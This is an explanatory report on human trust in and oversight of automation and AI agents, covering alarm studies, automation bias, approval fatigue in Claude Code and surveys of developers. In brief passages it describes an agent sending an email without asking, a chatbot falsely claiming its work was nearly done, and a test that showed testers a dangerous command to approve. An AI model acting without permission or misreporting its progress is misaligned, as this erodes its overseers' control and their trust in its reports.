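People whose alarm often missed failures responded to it as fast as people whose alarm was perfect, because they understood that it was right whenever it sounded. False alarms made people slower than having no alarm, presumably because people stopped to check the gauge.

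False alarms also seemed to make people trust the alarm less when it was silent. In the false-alarm group, silence always meant that the gauge was fine, so participants could have given the joystick their full attention until the alarm sounded. But they steered worse during silences than people with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Misses did not have a similar effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than misses.

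That conclusion needs some care, since each group had only eight people and the alarms were much worse than most employers would accept. The group with misses also did fairly well because they watched the gauge themselves and rarely overlooked a failure that the alarm had missed. Checking was worthwhile for them because half of all trials contained a failure, but Farah could hardly read 9,415 unflagged claims to find ten frauds.

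One explanation for the lopsided result is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove that difference in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3. Before each grid, a red or green cue indicated whether it did. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could notice both kinds of error equally well. Both kinds also lost participants the same number of points.

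Whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were right still made no difference to how far people followed the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, people gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of those were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to rely on a green cue. In some experiments the effect was less one-sided, and misses also reduced compliance a little.

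All four groups would have done better by following the cues and ignoring the pictures. Even people whose cues were right at least 90% of the time gave them too little weight.

### Alarms in hospitals and control rooms

Whether people behave this way at work is less certain, and two field studies of experienced staff reached different results. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which the monitors raised 5,070 alarms. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and the patient's condition called for treatment or a second opinion. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward were not actionable. Three quarters of the intensive care alarms correctly described the patient's state,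 but most of these needed no action.

The researchers then measured how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the averages from their statistical model.

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
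|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This looks like the *cry-wolf effect*, in which false alarms make people slow to answer real ones. On the ward, however, the typical response time hardly changed, with an observed median of 9.8 minutes in the quietest category and 8.3 in the noisiest. The difference was in the slowest responses. A quarter of alarms in the noisiest category went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the quietest. Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but their sample was too small to account for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

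A later study by the same group suggests that nurses were selective about which alarms they ignored. Bonafide, Localio, Holmes and colleagues (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, found that under 1% of alarms were actionable and that the average response took more than ten minutes. But according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They showed high functional specificity by treating the monitor as several alarms of different value, which is sensible when so few alarms are actionable. Some of the delay was unrelated to the alarms, though. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more, and response times grew by 15% with every hour of the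 shift.

A study of air traffic controllers found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar records around 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

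The false alert rate was much lower than in the hospital, which may be the whole explanation. But controllers could also watch the aircraft on the radar and judge for themselves whether an alert was real, while nurses in the second group of rooms or down the corridor couldn't see the situation and had to decide whether to walk over. An unanswered alert in the records of any alarm system may therefore mean that someone had stopped listening, or that they had already dealt with the problem.

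### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on alarms grew out of engineering, while psychologists and management researchers studied a similar problem by asking whether people would rather take advice from a machine or a person. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*. As *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises their finding, people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people were more likely to follow the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm.

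Lee and See had already cited research from 2002 in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it once they found it wasn't. In the same line of research, people rejected automated aids more often than human ones even though they said they preferred the automated ones, so a survey would have missed their aversion.

Dietvorst's "algorithm aversion" and Logg's "algorithm appreciation" conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's finding is about people who have watched an algorithm fail, and people can easily prefer an algorithm until that happens. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) compares the two studies and infers that stakes explain the difference, because Dietvorst's tasks included university admissions, while Logg's included predicting which songs would be popular, where a mistake does no harm. Stakes can't be the full explanation, however, since people also readily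 turn to AI for stock market forecasts, where mistakes are expensive.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) offers a better account, based on a meta-analysis of over 160 studies with more than 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think that the AI is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to consider them as individuals. Otherwise, they prefer the human. That would explain why people accept AI stock forecasts but may not want an AI to diagnose skin cancer, even when it is more accurate than a doctor (examples from MIT Sloan, 2025). Coders rated the tasks in the studies on both conditions, and the results fitted this proposal.

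The first condition is close to a truism, since we would expect people to prefer whatever they think works better. The second is more informative, because it means a more accurate system will not win over people who feel their case is special. These studies also compare AI with another human, and mostly measure what people prefer. At work, the alternative to an AI system is often the worker's own judgement, so the worker's confidence in that judgement matters too.

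*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field concerned, and self-confidence may be why. But in a 1996 comparison that Lee and See describe, pilots were more willing than students to hand tasks to automation, and the students had more confidence in themselves. The researcher attributed this to the pilots' familiarity with automation. Long-serving employees who are new to AI have the expert knowledge that may make people reluctant to hand over their work, but lack the experience with automation that may make them more willing.

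People can also be averse to a system that has made no mistakes. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* cites a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which a chatbot sold as well as professional human agents, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. The customers had seen no error and the sales pitch was just as good, so they must have been reacting to learning that the seller was a machine.

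For someone deciding how to use AI at work, whether staff override the right outputs matters more than whether they are generally averse to algorithms or appreciative of them. The same literature review mentions a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases, without any need to change their general attitude to algorithms.

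### Using AI without trusting it

Many people keep using chatbots after seeing them fail, although aversion research assumes that they will turn away. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, almost all of whom used AI chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, participants kept video diaries and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours each, in their homes and offices. Beacock and colleagues conclude that participants kept using AI because they felt greater *agency*, the capacity to act and to shape their own lives, and errors did little to change that.

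One participant, whom the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It kept saying the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt that its help over time, including in leaving a religious cult, far outweighed this failure. When a medical student called Sal got a made-up figure in some investment advice, he laughed it off, saying his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

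Beacock and colleagues take this as evidence that theories of trust no longer explain how people use AI. They argue that these theories assume people judge the machine, whereas their participants judged what it did for them. The survey behind the Human–AI Trust Scale gives this some support, since how often people used the AI had more to do with their affection for it than with their belief in its competence.

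However, the study recruited only daily users, so it can't rule out that errors drive people away. Anyone who gave up chatbots after a ruined presentation would not have been eligible. The researchers also acknowledge that interviews can't establish causes and that some of the gains in agency may be illusory. Rhonda, for instance, felt that she had gone from 60% of her potential to over 80%, but no one can check that.

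How far the study counts against the importance of trust also depends on what trust means. Rhonda seems to trust the chatbot in Lee and See's sense, because she expects it to help her reach her goals. But neither she nor Sal believes the chatbot is reliable, so the study is stronger evidence against the idea that trust has to rest on reliability than against the idea that trust matters. Another participant, Teddy, explained that if there was a small chance of an error and the impact would be low, "it's worth the risk". This closely matches Mayer and colleagues' view that people decide by weighing their trust against the risk.

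Dagmar, a German lawyer, used AI for translation in her practice but complained that its mistakes were hard to spot because they were so believable. Her case is more worrying than Sal's because she may depend on the output without being able to check it, even if she trusts it very little.

Self-confidence also mattered here. Participants who were sure of their own judgement blamed the chatbot when it got stuck, and moved on. Teddy, for example, switched to a rival product. Lila, who doubted herself, had it revise her work emails over and over and blamed herself for the wasted time. She believed whatever it produced must be better than anything she could write. An operator like her in Lee's plant would have left the pump on automatic, and may have been right to, but Lila had no way to measure whether the last draft was better than the first.

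### Measuring trust by what people do

Many researchers still infer trust from behaviour. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy an AI system is and count how often people follow it. If people follow the more trustworthy system more often, the researchers conclude that trust was well calibrated.

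Counting how often people agree with an AI can be a misleading way to measure their trust in it. Suppose a participant chooses between two answers and would be right 70% of the time alone. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. If she never looks at the AI's advice, she will still agree with it on 62% of questions: 56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong. If researchers improve the AI's accuracy to 90%, her agreement rises to 66%. She appears to have noticed the improvement and adjusted her trust, even though she still hasn't looked at the advice.

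Some experiments have used better designs. In the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation and rated their trust separately. Wiczorek and colleagues compared people's responses to each cue with their responses in trials without cues. Either method shows how the advice changed people's responses, but not whether trust caused the change.

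Benk and Sokol's second objection goes further. Calibration compares trust with how often the system is right, so it only makes sense if there is a right answer. They distinguish *small-world* problems, where someone could list the options and possible outcomes, from *large-world* problems, where nobody knows or can find out all of them. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the path with a storm approaching. An AI system correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the system about distance, but she might have done better to ask about shelter or turn back.

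They add that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People also adopt rules, follow routines or take small, reversible steps. An experiment that lets participants only accept or reject a recommendation can't detect any of these.

Some researchers would say the field only needs a stricter definition of good reliance, based on listing the possible outcomes, valuing each one and calculating the best decision. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has settled what the problem is. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and much office work is close enough to a small world for calibration to be useful. Whether a claim was fraudulent or an invoice was genuine usually has an answer, even if it comes late. Farah's job includes both kinds of problem. A researcher can mark it as a mistake if she accepts a draft that misreads the policy. But if she follows a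 recommendation to settle a disputed liability claim, nobody will ever learn what the court would have decided.

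## Supervising AI that is usually right

People can also stop checking a system without deciding to follow it. This happens most easily when the system is usually right, because the person supervising it rarely finds anything wrong. Employers often keep a human reviewer to catch the few errors an AI system makes, but as errors become rarer, the reviewer tends to catch a smaller share of them.

Suppose Marta supervises an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. It proposes 200 actions a day, and she approves or stops each one. At first, 0.5% of the actions are wrong, and she catches half of the errors. A year later, a better model has cut the error rate to 0.05%, but she catches only a tenth of the errors.

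| | First year | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share that Marta catches | 50% | 10% |
| Errors she stops per day | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Errors that get through per day | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The company is better off, because over 80% fewer errors get through. But Marta, who used to stop an error every two days, now stops one every 100 working days. If she stopped checking, 0.1 errors a day would get through instead of 0.09.

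### How a good record weakens checking

Each step in this decline can be sensible on its own. Marta sees fewer errors, so her trust in the agent grows, and after a long good record one new error does little to lower it. She has other work, so she moves her attention there. She compares fewer payments with the original invoices and reads the rest faster. With less practice, she becomes worse at recognising a suspicious invoice. When she misses one, the payment looks correct to her, which gives her another reason to check less.

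Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, describes most of these steps. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Sharpe goes further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), arguing that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Marta has to click on every payment, so she can't drift off completely, but she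 can click without thinking, just as an operator can fill in a log.

Taking over from the machine is also hard, because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time to do that in an emergency.

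Bainbridge also mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Marta may have paid invoices by hand for ten years before the agent arrived, but her successor may never have done it.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that people have to supervise computers whose decisions they may not be able to judge. If a computer decides faster than a person and considers more, the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how a person can tell which decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task is easier in some jobs than in others. Marta can check a bank account number against the supplier's records however clever the agent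 is, but a programmer who reviews thousands of lines of unfamiliar code is much closer to the position Bainbridge described.

Later research on automation is consistent with this. Lecture slides hosted by NASA summarise the research as a trade-off in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation.

### Complacency and automation bias

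*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes require. Marta is complacent if she approves payments without opening invoices she should open. *Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation, or missing what the system misses, instead of looking for other evidence. Marta shows automation bias if the agent labels a forged invoice "verified" and she takes the label as proof.

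In the classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the faults. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing the faults it missed. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people did well with either system. Evidently they could see the faults, but missed them because they were busy with the other tasks.

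Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research together with research on automation bias, which had usually been studied separately. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They concluded that automation bias also depends partly on attention, so the two overlap. Trust alone therefore can't explain why people miss errors. If Marta's manager gives her a second task one week, she may miss more of the agent's errors even though she trusts it no more than before.

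### When checking less makes sense

A missed error doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults, because they sometimes have to look elsewhere. Before calling an operator complacent, researchers need to work out how often the operator should have looked.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty than necessary, which supports the claim that they were complacent. But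 the model's best strategy is the same no matter how reliable the automation is. That can't be true in general, because a machine that never failed wouldn't need monitoring.

Whether Marta should check carefully depends on how much an error costs. Suppose careful checking takes her two hours a day, costs the company £60 a day, and catches half the errors. In the first year it stops 0.5 errors a day, so it pays for itself if the average error costs more than £120. After the upgrade it would stop only 0.05 a day, so the average error would have to cost more than £1,200. If a typical error is a duplicate payment that costs £200 to recover, Marta was right to check carefully in the first year and is right to stop now and give her attention to work where it does more good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions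 themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

But suppose one error in 20 sends £50,000 to a fraudster. The average error then costs £2,690, and careful checking saves more than twice what it costs. If Marta still catches only a tenth of the errors, she is complacent. Even if her trust is well calibrated because she knows the agent's error rate exactly, she has misjudged how much its errors cost.

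She is unlikely to learn this from experience. The agent makes a £50,000 error about once in 200 working days, and she would catch one about every 2,000 working days, or eight years. Until then, the errors she catches would look much like those of an agent that made only cheap mistakes, so somebody else has to tell her what a rare error could cost.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Marta's catch rates are invented, but experiments with doctors have measured real ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on clinical questions with and without the help of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. They resisted its wrong advice in 65% of the cases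 where they had been right, which means they abandoned a correct judgement in over a third of them.

Physicians were more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, whether or not the advice was right. With such a citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one, and resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. The comparison seems to be based on physicians' ratings of whether a citation supported the advice rather than random assignment, so the advice with citations may also have been more plausible in other ways.

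Experience partly protects doctors from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But 30% of the suggestions were wrong, too many for the system to count as usually right. The study shows automation bias, and it can't show whether doctors become less vigilant after months of good advice.

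A trial with pathologists looks more reassuring, but its harm rates don't show how often the AI's errors misled them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI system. The pathologists were more accurate with it overall. Accuracy got worse in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 (0.2%) met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Those percentages count all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was wrong in 2% of observations, for example, 0.2% would mean that one in ten of its errors did harm. Researchers need to divide by the number of AI errors to judge how well people supervise AI, but they need to count all cases to judge whether using it is worthwhile.

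Comparing the doctor and AI together with the AI alone is another way to measure what a supervisor adds. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several randomised trials that made this comparison. In one by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. A doctor may correct some of the AI's errors and overrule some of its correct answers, and the average result doesn't show how often each happens. Still, these trials suggest that employers can't assume a human reviewer will improve a good system's results. Giving the reviewer explanations may not help either. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations lowered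 clinicians' accuracy, and that adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Approving what an agent does

People who supervise AI agents have to judge actions as well as answers, often before the actions happen. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one result as *approval fatigue*, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

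Usage records in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) show that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the AI agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from vetting each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

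People's reasons for interrupting an AI agent suggest that they weren't mainly looking for danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop a harmful action. Interrupting also can't stop an action that takes effect at once, such as sending an email to a customer. Only about 0.8% of actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models appeared to be irreversible, but these are the actions that most need checking in advance.

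The records also can't show how much of the change comes from learning, because people who disliked the agent presumably gave it up long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because less went wrong, or because they were watching less closely.

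Anthropic later tested more directly whether people read what they approve. In the experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

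Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have been less careful than usual. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50, which could explain some of the decline. Even so, a catch rate of 5% for a command meant to look dangerous suggests that the invented 10% in Marta's example may be too high.

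In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention they pay, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This contrast is better evidence, and it suggests that people think about what the agent is trying to do but approve the individual steps with little thought. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

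### What developers report about their checks

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers who used coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code can't replace reading the agent's requests for approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

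The measure is broad, since it counts a developer who closely reviews everything except requests to use the internet. The share of developers who often approved actions without close review was highest for internet use and access to outside tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). So developers were somewhat selective, as they should be if they are saving their attention for what matters.

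Other results are harder to explain as a sensible way to save effort. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review than others did for six of the seven types. Developers who gave agents more independence did not use more safeguards to compensate. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But all of this is self-reported, and developers who know about the risks may be more aware of their own lapses or more willing to admit them.

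Many developers have too much to check. In the survey, 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Most (83%) felt that agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents both felt this and found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Bainbridge's operators missed faults because almost nothing happened, but developers with too much to review have just as much reason to skip a check.

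### Regretting what an agent did well

People new to agents care a great deal about approving at least some actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a general-purpose agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated several things from 1 to 5, including how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

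| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in some files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without asking, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One had explicitly told the agent to send the email and still felt it should have stopped for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even though it did the job properly. The same regret appeared when the agent saved a schedule to a folder without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

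Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, not because the stakes were high. The researchers had classed the assignment check as a higher-stakes task, yet it caused no similar loss of trust. There, the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it, so the agent did nothing irreversible. The email also had the lowest success rating, which could explain some of the lower trust. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and that separating the causes would take another experiment.

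The students wanted the agent to ask for their approval, but this doesn't show that they would review its requests carefully. They spent under an hour with the agent, and each request was new to them. After several hundred emails, many of them might approve a message as automatically as the testers approved a dangerous command. The study does suggest which actions people think they should check, and an agent that asked only before those actions would give them fewer requests to read.

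### What happens when everyone checks less

This section has so far covered only how people's checks affect their own work. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens to AI products when many users stop checking. It defines trust as reduced monitoring and models it with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread because people copy them.

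In the model, a user deals with one AI developer for ten rounds. The developer offers either safe AI, which costs more to make, or unsafe AI, which brings a penalty. Some users always adopt the product and never check it, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using the product if they find it unsafe. Trusting users also start by checking every round, but after three safe rounds they check only a quarter of the time. The last group checks less often after repeated bad experience instead.

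The study's numbers show how safe AI can lead users to stop checking, which can then reward developers for being unsafe. Safe AI gives a user 4 points a round. Suppose each check takes away 1 point. While developers are safe, a user who always checks earns 3 points a round, a trusting user about 3.5, and a user who never checks 4, so never checking spreads. A safe developer earns 3.5 points a round. With a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from users who never check, but an average of only 0.39 from users who check and leave. If everyone adopts the product at first, a developer earns more by being unsafe once about 89% of users never check.

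When checking the AI deducted few points from users, developers in the simulation came to build safe AI and kept doing so. When each check deducted 0.5 points, safety rose and fell in cycles as users checked less, developers exploited this, and users became watchful again. At 1 point, most users stopped checking, developers turned unsafe, and users then abandoned AI. When Bashir and colleagues had users learn by trial and error instead of copying others, enough users still checked occasionally at 1 point to discourage unsafe AI, and checking became too rare to do so only at larger deductions. The deduction at which checking stops keeping AI safe therefore depends on how people learn.

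The model has three possible long-run outcomes: users reject unsafe AI, widely adopt it, or widely adopt safe AI. Wide adoption of safe AI can last only if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety. But a large penalty doesn't guarantee this outcome, because if users have given up on AI, developers have no reason to make it safe. Bashir and colleagues conclude that it must also be practical for users to check the AI at least occasionally.

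So a check may be worth more than it saves Marta's own company, since it also helps keep the developer honest for everyone else. But each company has a reason to leave the checking to others. The model also optimistically assumes that a check always reveals whether the product is safe. If real checks miss nine errors in ten, developers have much less to fear from them.

### Who takes the blame

When the agent pays a fraudster, the log shows that Marta approved the payment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like hers a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. A nominal supervisor can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the system and its builders, even though she had little control over what the system did.

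Whether Marta deserves the blame depends on what a careful person could have done in her place. She bears some of it if the screen showed that the supplier's bank details had changed that morning and she had time to look, but none if the forged invoice matched every record she could see. The difficult case is one where she could have caught this error, but hardly anyone could give full attention to 200 nearly perfect payments a day for a year. If reviewers in her job typically catch a tenth of the errors, her employer can predict that nine out of ten will get through, whoever does the reviewing, so it can't treat each one as a personal lapse. A legal duty to have a human oversee the system doesn't make reviewers any better at catching errors.

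An inquiry can divide responsibility more fairly. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB criticised the officers, the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system.

Supervisors who expect no blame might check even less, but fear of the consequences doesn't reliably make people check well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who worried more about security and privacy did not use more safeguards. Marta might also protect herself from blame by stopping any payment that looks slightly odd, which would delay honest suppliers without necessarily catching a good forgery.

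Bainbridge considered monitoring automation one of the worst kinds of job because it is "very boring but very responsible" and gives people no chance to gain or keep the skills the responsibility requires. She described an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She used the example to show how much people value their skills, but switching to manual was also a reasonable choice for operators who would have to answer for the result.

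## Repairing trust after a failure

If Marta's agent has paid a fraudster, her colleagues may refuse to work with it even after an inquiry has settled who was to blame and the vendor has fixed the flaw. The company then has to decide what to tell them and what to change. Researchers first studied this problem in people accused of doing something wrong at work, and found that the best reply depends on the accusation.

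### Apology and denial

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students on business courses to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that references at her previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version, she had supposedly not known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence). In the other, she had supposedly done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). The applicant then either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

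Apology generally worked better when the applicant was accused of incompetence, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Based on the published coefficients, whether the reply matched the accusation in this way explained about 19% of the variation in how honest she seemed, but only 4% of the variation in whether students would hire her and 2% in how much responsibility they would give her. It made no significant difference to how competent she seemed.

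In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation alone lowered trust sharply, although the recruiter had no proof. Judging by the pilot ratings, an apology or a denial restored much of the lost trust but generally left it below its starting level.

### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to how people interpret a single act. Most people assume that a skilled accountant can have a bad day but an unskilled one can't do excellent work by accident, so they treat one success as good evidence of skill and one mistake as weak evidence against it. They reason the other way about honesty, assuming that honest people never cheat but dishonest people behave well when it suits them or when someone is watching.

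A falsified return is much stronger evidence about an accountant's honesty than an honest one. Suppose half of all accountants never falsify a return, while the other half falsify one in ten. Ten honest returns raise the chance that an accountant is honest only from 50% to 74%, while one falsified return lowers it to zero.

An apology confirms that the person was responsible and signals that they will do better. After a mistake, admitting responsibility does little harm to trust, and the prospect of improvement helps a lot. After a lie, a denial that leaves some doubt repairs trust better than an apology, because admitting the lie is very damaging and few people believe the person will improve.

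In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent, and the same pattern appeared. They trusted her less when the ruling contradicted her reply, whether she had denied something she did or apologised for something she didn't do. But when the board found her guilty in the dishonesty version, students who had heard her falsely deny it rated her about as highly on most measures as students who had heard her confess. The experiments show what audiences reward, which is a poor guide to what an accused person ought to say. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers may need to reward honesty more.

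In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two laboratory studies that declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it doesn't remove the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will improve.

### Repair by a whole organisation

The usual advice to companies in a crisis is to apologise. Fuoli et al. point out that this conflicts with the experiments on individuals, in which denial worked better than apology after accusations of deliberate wrongdoing. However, a company finds it harder than a job applicant does to keep up a false denial, because many of its employees know what happened.

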